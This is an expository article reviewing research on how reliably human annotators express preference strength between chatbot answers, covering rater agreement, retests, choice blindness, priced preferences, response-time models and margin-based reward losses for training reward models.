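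Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves and not from raters' habits or chance. For one rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging over k raters divides the noise by k, so if one rating has reliability R, the average has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With four raters, repeatability is 0.56 for text and 0.64 for audio, and with about nine it is 0.74 and 0.81. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 28 raters for text and 20 for audio. These figures are for slider ratings of single answers, and ratings of how much better one answer is than another may be more or less repeatable.

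Raters agreed much less about which of two answers was better. One person's ratings favored the same answer as the whole panel's on about 60% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%, and the panel's ratings included that person's own. On a subset of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues randomly split the raters for each format into two halves, and the halves agreed on the better answer only 54 to 56% of the time. The slider ratings were also less reliable on this subset. Average ratings can separate good answers from bad ones across many prompts even when two answers to the same prompt are too close to tell apart.

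The same noise makes it hard to interpret one of the study's main results, that text and audio raters preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Two halves of the same group agreed barely more often, so this figure alone doesn't show that listeners and readers want different things. But a separate test found that the format shifted preferences on some prompts.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide how many people to ask. One person matched the panel on 76 to 78% of prompts where an AI model rated the two answers very differently, but on only 49 to 52% where its ratings were closest. They propose two raters for prompts where the AI ratings differ widely and three for the rest. That many raters may be enough to predict what a panel of nine would say, but the panel is unreliable on small-margin pairs. If 55% of people prefer an answer, a majority of nine randomly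 chosen people will favour it only 62% of the time.

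## Can people say reliably how much better one answer is?

Few developers can pay for dozens of judgments of every pair, but asking an annotator how much better the chosen answer is adds almost nothing to the cost. The rating is useful only if the same annotator would give it again and other annotators mean the same thing by it.

### Sorting a difference into categories

To rate a pair, an annotator judges how far apart the answers are and then picks the label that fits. Guidelines can describe the labels, but each annotator still decides where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins. Two people who see the same difference can choose different labels if they draw that line in different places.

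An annotator's ratings vary even when the cutoffs between ratings stay fixed. Suppose answer A is better by 1.5 units, and the annotator's impression of the difference varies normally around that value with a standard deviation of 1. The annotator calls a difference from 0 to 1 "slightly better", from 1 to 2 "better", and above 2 "much better". The annotator will rate A "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 38% and "much better" 31%, and will prefer B the other 7% of the time. If the annotator judges the pair twice, the two judgments will favor the same answer 88% of the time but give the same rating only 30% of the time. Statisticians call this a threshold model, and some loss functions for reward models build on it.

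In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from AI systems and could declare a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Most of their disagreements were therefore about how large a difference has to be before it counts, rather than about which idea was better.

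### How many categories can people use?

Psychologists have measured how many categories people can keep apart. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. As the set grew, the information in each judgment levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error.

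A rating on NVIDIA's six-step scale can carry at most 2.6 bits, one for which answer is better and 1.6 for how much better. That is about as much as listeners conveyed when judging tones. A 100-point slider could carry 6.6 bits, but annotators would probably not use most of them. The comparison with tones is loose because chatbot answers differ in many ways, not just one like pitch.

The psychologist Donald Laming, in *Weber's Law* (2017), denies that people have a fixed internal scale. He argues that they judge each stimulus against the previous one and the response they gave to it, and that even this comparison is "little better than ordinal". If annotators work this way, they might rate the same pair "much better" after a run of near-ties and "slightly better" after a run of glaring mistakes. Loudness experiments do show that the previous sound influences judgments, which shift towards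 it when both sounds are tones, but much less when a tone follows a hiss.

Other results count against Laming's account. In an experiment with eight line lengths, people did poorly when they had to report how much the length changed from one line to the next. This would be surprising if they normally identified lines by judging such changes. The result is also a problem for graded ratings, where people have to report the size of a difference.

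Hagerty and Birnbaum got more encouraging results in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison* (1978). They asked people to judge differences and ratios between two stimuli, and to compare the difference in one pair with that in another. The order of the responses fitted a theory in which people compare two stimuli by subtracting one value from the other. People can therefore rank differences consistently under some conditions, even if the labels they give those differences shift.

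### The same people three days later

The most direct test of a rating is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

| First rating | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41–75% |

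The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 36, so the difference could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because only ten people supplied all the comparisons and some may have been more consistent than others. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 150 comparisons in each group.

Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so those who didn't repeat their preference hadn't necessarily reversed it. Someone who chose at random among the five options would favor the same answer as before 40% of the time, not 50%.

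The pairs were also atypical, because an AI model had selected 15 of 100 candidates for each participant, favouring those in which access to the user's memories made a substantial difference to the answer. Most datasets contain closer pairs, and people would presumably repeat their choices less often on those. The reported figures cover only which answer people preferred, so they don't show how often people who rated an answer "much better" gave it the same rating again.

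### How closely annotators agree

Retests are rare, so researchers more often compare annotators with each other. A common measure is quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings in an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same six steps. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843, and also dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after similar cleaning.

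The higher figures describe the cleaned data, not how well annotators agree, because keeping the three most similar ratings out of five would raise kappa even if everyone rated at random. A high kappa is also weak evidence that annotators agree on the strength of a preference. Two annotators who always chose the same answer but picked one of the three strengths at random would score 0.77 or 0.86, depending on whether the formula treats −1 and 1 as one step apart or two.

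Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed individual judgments without this cleaning. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they inferred preferences from separate ratings of the two answers. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

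People can disagree like this even if each of them would give the same ratings again. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements and concluded that more than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. But they inferred these causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators.

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger ratings predict agreement about which answer is better. They held out one rating at a time from HelpSteer3-Preference and kept the cases in which the other annotators all chose the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

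The data cleaning guarantees the 100% figure. It removes any pair whose three ratings span more than two points, so a pair rated both 2 and −1 is dropped, while one rated only 1 and −1 is kept. If either of the other two annotators rated an answer "better" or "much better", the third can't have preferred the other answer, and annotators can disagree about which answer is better only when all three chose "slightly better". So the test would have come out this way even if strength predicted nothing in the raw data.

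HelpSteer2-Preference offers weak evidence that slight preferences are easier to sway. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and "slightly better" ratings accounted for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. Presentation order may have tipped close decisions, but the second answers may also have come from stronger models more often.

### Llama 2's accuracy by rating

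In 2023, Meta published influential figures on the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbot. Annotators chose between two answers and rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and counted how often each gave the chosen answer the higher score.

| Test pairs | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
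|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |

Accuracy falls with every step down the scale, so the ratings carry some information. But low accuracy can come from unreliable labels, a poor model or both. If the annotator and the model make independent errors about which answer most people would prefer, they will agree 54.7% of the time when one is always right and the other is right 54.7% of the time. They will agree about as often when each is right 65% of the time.

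The table shows that model error affects accuracy. On the helpfulness pairs, both models were scored against the same labels, but the safety model matched 16 percentage points fewer of the "significantly better" choices. The fall in accuracy might therefore reflect pairs that are hard for a model, even if annotators would repeat their choices. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other more often when the answers were more distinct, which suggests that label noise contributes too.

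Two details of the data complicate the comparison. Meta left out safety pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, which probably removed some labels the safety model would have failed to match. The lowest category also mixes pairs that are close in value with pairs the annotator couldn't judge.

### Annotators who miss a swap

Two 2026 papers question whether annotators have stable preferences to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In the original experiment, people chose between faces and detected only 13% of the swaps at the time.

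Wu asked 50 online workers each to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer, said it was the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, Wu showed the answer they had rejected instead.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, this participant praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

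The justifications show that some people who missed the swap still remembered something about the answer they had chosen. About a third of the justifications (69) matched the original choice, 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to assign to either. The page didn't show the other answer or the letter of the original choice, so participants had to remember the text to detect a swap. Those who missed it might still make the same choice if they saw both answers again, but Wu didn't test that.

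Wu then simulated unreliable annotators by randomly flipping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training two small reward models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. The damage was easier to see in the average reward gap, which halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

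A smaller reward gap is partly to be expected, because the Bradley–Terry model should learn smaller gaps from noisier labels. If 90% of people choose answer A and a random 16% of the labels are flipped, A's share falls to 77% and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.22. A is still ahead, so a model that fits these labels exactly loses no accuracy. But the reward gap it learns is only about half as large, although nobody's preference has changed.

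Flipping labels also made the models worse at choosing answers. Wu used the smaller models to select the best of up to 64 answers and scored the selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. Yet the scores each model gave its own selections kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

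Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on close pairs, but the evidence comes from language models, which were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak.

People missed 91% of the swaps, but that figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the choices after they are recorded. The human experiment shows that people can fail to recognise their own choices. The simulation separately shows that reward models can be trained on many wrong labels without an obvious loss of accuracy.

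### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that some ratings don't express a preference. They use the term **non-attitude**, from research on political opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same survey question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator rated a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Another gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same dangerous way of operating a nuclear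 reactor. These ratings are hard to explain by any coherent view.

Most of the ratings were more consistent than this. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical prompts, and the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them, or 20%. The chatbot's answers differed in about half of those 136, so different scores may have been justified. But the median annotator's rate was higher, at 56%, presumably because some consistent people contributed many of the pairs. In PluriHarms, 71% of the paired ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

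For 44 discrepancies in PRISM, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, as with greetings. They classified another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking, and that a sample of only inconsistent ratings can't show how common non-attitudes are.

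Inconsistency may also bias the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who rates everything close to 100 will look consistent even without reading carefully.

Both datasets contain ratings of single items. These may be harder to repeat than comparisons, which let the annotator judge each answer against the other.

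### Where ratings are consistent

People are sometimes quite consistent when they rate how similar two texts are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. In 24 repeated judgments, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. They also gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks with identical answers.

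This is better evidence about size than the three-day retest, because it counts exact ratings, not just direction. But similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, since it depends less on taste. The sample is also small, so even if the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for repeating an overall rating would run from 47% to 82%.

Agreement on single answers can be much closer. Nine people rated 300 answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the scores of any two of them had an average correlation of 0.967. Even this does not guarantee reliable differences. Suppose 0.967 is the reliability of one person's scores, and the scores of two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9 because easy prompts tend to get two good answers. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real variation but none of the noise, so the reliability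 of the difference is only

(0.967 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.67.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two, so their ratings of preference strength can be checked against the difference in scores. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90. The scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference, and most often by 1 point in pairs with a slight preference. When the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs, so they seem to notice differences when comparing answers that their separate scores don't show.

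These results suggest that "much better" means a larger difference than "slightly better". But the correlation comes from averaged ratings with outliers removed, and annotators gave both kinds of rating in the same sitting, so they may have matched the second to the first. A more independent check would compare rated strength with a measure that isn't a rating, such as how much people would pay to get the better answer.

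## Do prices, response times or agreement reveal strength of preference?

Annotators can say how much better one answer is than another, but "much better" means different things to different people. Researchers have therefore tried to measure strength of preference using prices, response times, or the number of people who agree.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to compare pairs of answers to prompts. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The five produced more than 25,000 of these judgments, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. By their own account, naming a price took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One pair with a high value, 6.34, responded to a request for common data structures, and the worse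 answer was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", one more formally.

To train on a payment w, Whitfill and Slocum replace the standard loss with

(r_better − r_worse − w)².

This loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the payment, whereas the standard loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) applies the same idea to DPO. If the payments are accurate and cover every prompt and answer, this kind of training always finds the best available model, which training on binary choices can't guarantee.

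CDPO predicted payments for held-out pairs with a 56% lower mean squared error than ordinary DPO. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because CDPO, unlike DPO, was trained on the kind of label used in the test. A regression loss also pulls a model's predictions toward the average, which can lower the error by itself. Suppose that payments and DPO's gaps each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.3. The mean squared error is then 1.4. Multiplying every gap by 0.3 lowers it to 0.91, a 35% improvement, without adding any information about which differences are large.

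Whitfill and Slocum also found that payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution predicts, and they count this against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes how judgments of a single pair vary, whereas the spread of value differences across pairs depends on which pairs the researchers selected.

A more convincing test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could compare the models as wholes. DPO and CDPO each picked a model from judgments of the individual prompts. Annotators considered CDPO's pick at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap, presumably because annotators sometimes liked both models equally. The prices therefore helped resolve trade-offs between prompts, as intended. However,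 annotators may have made their overall choice by adding up their own prices, and the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

They then used each method to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real payments.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
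| Same, pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where annotators would pay more and worse on matters of style, as expected if payments shift training towards large improvements. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning (TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval), the methods were within half a point of each other. None of these results is reported with a margin of error, and they depend heavily on the training settings. CDPO's 51.6% rose to 65% with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model and fell to 34% with a stronger one, though CDPO still beat DPO on the payment-weighted measure in both cases.

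In a separate simulation, a reward model supplied the exact value differences, and CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. This shows how useful accurate measures of these differences would be, but it doesn't test whether people can supply them.

### What a stated payment assumes

The annotators never actually paid, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. If annotators exaggerated every price by the same factor, that wouldn't change which model is best. It would matter if they exaggerated more on some topics, perhaps because medical accuracy sounds as if it should be worth a lot. The annotators also hadn't written the prompts, so they were pricing answers they had no use for.

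Treating $5 as five times as valuable as $1 assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a dollar usually matters less to a richer person, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments. This removes differences in wealth, but also real differences in how much is at stake. Suppose one annotator prices two medical corrections at $10 and $30, and another prices two spelling corrections at 10 and 30 cents. After the division, their payments are identical. Giving everyone a similar mix of prompts would avoid this problem, but people who care more about every answer would still count the same as people who hardly care.

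Only one annotator judged each training pair. Annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, so putting a price on a preference doesn't remove disagreement about which answer is better.

### How a decision takes time

Response times are easy to record and can indicate how strongly someone prefers an option. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of two people who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne probably found the $40 more attractive and is probably the more patient of the two.

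The standard account of such times is the **drift-diffusion model**. Someone comparing answers A and B notices one point after another, some in favor of A and some in favor of B, and keeps a running balance. The balance starts at zero. It drifts towards the better answer at an average speed v, which represents the value difference, and noise of size s pushes it up and down along the way. When the balance reaches a, the person chooses A, and when it reaches −a, they choose B. A higher boundary a means a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence. The model gives both the choice probability and the average time:

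P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

average time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2va/s². The tanh in the second formula rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The average time is longest when v is zero, where it equals a²/s².

The table sets a and s to 1. Its last two columns show how many judgments of one pair it takes to estimate v with a standard error of 0.1. The variance formulas come from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

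| Drift v | Share choosing A | Average time | Judgments needed, choices only | Judgments needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 104 | 101 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 238 | 131 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,415 | 207 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 10,100 | 301 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 74,600 | 400 |

Near indifference, doubling v shortens the average decision by only 1%, so recording response times barely reduces the number of judgments needed. When v rises from 3 to 4, the average time falls by a quarter, but the choice share hardly changes because people already choose A nearly every time. Response times therefore help most when preferences are so strong that choice shares barely change with strength.

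Researchers can also use response times to tell whether people choose A consistently because the difference is large or because they are cautious. A drift of 2 with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1 with a boundary of 2 both lead people to choose A 98.2% of the time, but the average times are 0.48 and 1.93, respectively. Researchers could also use times to tell whether judgments are noisier on one prompt than another, if people are equally cautious on both. But doubling the drift v, boundary a and noise s together changes neither the choices nor the times, so researchers still have to fix one of the three by assumption.

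### What times reveal without a model of the noise

The figures in the table are correct only if the drift-diffusion model is correct. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) make weaker assumptions in *Time Will Tell*. They assume that on each occasion a person feels a momentary difference between A and B, chooses whichever seems better at that moment, and answers faster when the difference is larger. The noise in this difference must average zero but can otherwise have almost any distribution, and the researcher doesn't need to know how much faster people answer as the difference grows.

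Under these assumptions, choices alone don't even show which option is better on average. Suppose someone feels that B is ahead by 1 on 60% of occasions and that A is ahead by 2 on the other 40%. They choose B more often, but A is ahead by 0.2 on average. Response times would suggest a problem, because the person would choose A faster than B, but they wouldn't prove that A is ahead on average unless we knew how speed depends on the size of the difference.

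Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that A has at least as high an average value as B if, at every point in time, at least as many choices have gone to A as to B. If p is A's share of all choices, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the proportions of A's and B's choices that people make within time t, the condition is

p F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) F_B(t) for every t.

This is because every choice made within two seconds comes from a momentary difference larger than some size k, which is the same for both options. If at least as many of these choices are for A as for B, differences larger than k favor A at least as often as B. When this holds for every k, the average difference can't favor B.

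If A wins 60 of 100 choices but B wins 15 of the 20 fastest, the condition fails and the test doesn't show which option is preferred. With enough data, the condition always holds when the choices and times come from a standard drift-diffusion model, or when the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. A researcher who believes one of those models can therefore use this test and still learn which option is preferred.

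A second theorem compares the sizes of differences, assuming symmetric noise. Suppose A wins 80 of 100 choices. The momentary difference falls below zero in the 20 choices A loses, so by symmetry it rises above twice its average in 20 others. These last 20 are the fastest choices of A. The time by which people had made a quarter of A's 80 choices therefore corresponds to twice the average difference, and a shorter time means a larger average difference. If A won only 60, we would use the time by which people had made two-thirds of those choices. Comparing average or median times could give the wrong order.

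If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can predict choices between options that nobody has compared. Suppose people choose B over C 80% of the time and make 62.5% of those choices within three seconds, so that half of all choices between B and C are choices of B made within that time. If people choose A over C 90% of the time and make three-quarters of those choices within three seconds, the theorem predicts that they will choose A over B 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time. Thurstone's Case V would predict 67% and Bradley–Terry 69%, but each relies on an assumed curve, while this prediction comes from observed times.

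The theorems require the full distribution of response times for each pair, and therefore many judgments. Comparing pairs also requires the link between difference and speed to be the same for each pair, which is false if one pair takes longer to read. The second theorem gives the order of the differences but not whether one is twice as large as another.

### Experiments with quick decisions

Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether real response times are too noisy to reveal strength of preference. In one experiment, 61 people each began by deciding whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who took longer tended to be less averse to losses across all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. One response time therefore helped to rank people by loss aversion when they had all made the same choice.

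For three other experiments, on lotteries, delayed payments and sharing money, the researchers selected problems on which most people chose the same option, and studied the people who chose it. The correlations between these people's response times and their preferences, estimated from all their choices, ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, in groups of about 20 to 25 people. In two of the experiments, people faced every problem twice. Lottery choices that they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices that they repeated.

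Slow decisions were the most informative. Konovalov and Krajbich used only the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, ignored the choices themselves, and obtained estimates that correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which decisions are rarely slow when the preference is strong but can be fast by chance when it is weak. A slow decision is therefore good evidence that a preference is weak, but not of how weak it is or which option the person prefers.

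These choices involved only a few numbers on a screen, and people made most of them in one to three seconds. Reading two 300-word answers takes more than two minutes at an ordinary pace, so variation in reading time could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time.

### Response times in preference learning

Several methods for training reward models now build on the drift-diffusion model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combined choices and times in an algorithm that picks its own questions and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and to comparisons that someone else has already collected. If Y is 1 when the person chooses A and −1 otherwise, and the boundary and noise are both 1, then

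reward gap = average Y / average time.

At a drift of 3, for example, the average Y is 0.995 and the average time is 0.33, which gives 3.

Most pairs have only one judgment, so the average time for a pair has to come from a model fitted to other pairs, and any error in it would distort the reward gap. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates of both the reward gap, r₀, and the average time, t. They then fit the final gap r by minimizing

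(Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t)²,

where T is the observed time. The middle term corrects for how much slower or faster than expected the judgment was, and with it, small errors in the two rough estimates nearly cancel. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they proved that the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if training uses only choices, but far more slowly if it also uses times. Their loss beat choice-only training in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with image preferences.

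Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference of people who disagree, which pooled choices alone can't reveal. Each anonymous person makes one choice, and the method gives faster choices more weight. With a boundary of 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3.0, which falls to 1.0 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit and almost nothing at 2 units. The average of the weighted choices, counting those for B as negative, converges to the average value difference. In the earlier example about Pell Grants, the minority who valued the information at 10 would typically decide about seven times as fast as the majority who valued it at −1, so their choices would get more weight.

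The method can estimate the boundary, but it assumes that everyone has the same one. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, it did about as well as a version given the boundary. Estimates from choices alone remained biased however much data was used. But if people differ in caution, a hasty person will seem to have strong preferences. For example, an annotator who clicks after 0.05 units without reading gets a weight of 19.

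*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new person from a few example comparisons. It proves that choices alone aren't enough for this to work for every possible person, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Like the other methods, it treats the drift as the difference in reward. This assumption is doubtful for the pair of answers that differ by one misspelled word. Anyone who notices the mistake will probably choose the clean version at once, so the speed will look like a strong preference. In such cases, response times measure how easy the comparison is, just as choice frequencies do.

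### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* uses a signal such as response time only to rank comparisons by strength of preference, so it needs no formula for converting time into strength. It ranks them within groups, called strata, where the signal should mean the same thing. One stratum might contain a single annotator's judgments of answers of similar length. If that annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, the method ranks the first as the stronger preference but ignores the size of the time difference. With strata like this, it never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's.

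The reward model then learns to reproduce each ranking. At the bottom of every ranking is an artificial item, the anchor, with a fixed score of zero. The loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Luce's choice axiom to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the top item from the whole list, then the next from what remains. Suppose a stratum has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the stronger preference a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1. The probability of the correct ranking is

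e²/(e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 0.49.

If the model swapped the two gaps, the probability would be only 0.22, so the loss would be higher. The Bradley–Terry loss would not change. The anchor makes the model learn direction as well as strength, because a negative gap would put a comparison below zero. With only one comparison in a stratum, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include comparisons that have no strength signal.

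The paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a reward model has learned the sizes of the differences between items. This is the correlation between the true and predicted absolute differences for random pairs of items. A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing about these sizes, and 1 is perfect. Calculating it requires the true values, so it is mainly useful in simulations.

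The first experiments used only simulated data, including the response times. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five strata, each with a different typical speed. Bradley–Terry training gave a distance correlation of 0.50 to 0.53, depending on how the researchers generated the choices and times. ResponseRank raised it to between 0.56 and 0.68, and matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. When the researchers put all the comparisons in one stratum, ResponseRank's correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below Bradley–Terry's, so using raw times did more harm than good when people worked at different speeds. Because the simulated times were shorter for larger differences by design, the experiments show that ResponseRank can use such a signal but don't test whether real annotators' times contain one.

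Even with Bradley–Terry training, the reward model learned a good deal about the sizes of preferences, because it could compare many items with related features and the true values varied smoothly with those features. This was also true when the simulated choices contained no errors.

### Agreement between annotators

The language-model experiments used real judgments from MultiPref. The researchers trained reward models on one of the four judgments of each pair and tried three signals of strength: the annotator's response time, the annotator's rating of the preference as slight or clear, and agreement among all four annotators. The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts one side's total from the other's and divides by four. For example, if two annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (2 + 0.5 −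 0.5)/4 = 0.5. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on other kinds of prompts.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotation time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 55.6% |

Ordering comparisons by annotation time worked no better than ordering them at random. This was not a fair test of response times, because the recorded time also included extra ratings and written justifications. The small gain from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but it may also understate what ratings can do, since a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different rating to rank them against.

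Agreement gave a clear improvement, reaching the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each agreement score required four judgments, while the Bradley–Terry model used one per pair, so a developer would pay for many more judgments to save those pairs. The extra judgments may also have helped by showing which labels were unreliable, regardless of the size of the preference. The paper's remaining experiments, on simulated robots and driving, used exact reward differences as the signal, and many of the gains were within the margin of error.

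Agreement is a direct estimate of discriminability, so it can mislead in the same ways as choice frequencies. In this case, it is also mixed with rated strength.

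## What do margin-based reward losses assume, and do they help?

A developer who has a measure of preference strength, such as a rating, a price or the agreement of several annotators, still has to decide how the reward model should learn from it. ResponseRank uses only the order of the measurements. Most other methods turn "slightly better" and "much better" into numbers and put them into the standard loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The effect is easiest to see for a single pair that many annotators have judged, because one can then calculate the reward gap that minimizes the average loss.

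### Subtracting a margin

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta subtracted a number m, which it called the margin, from the reward gap:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

Meta wanted the reward model to give more widely separated scores to answers that differ more. In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". In another, each value was a third as large.

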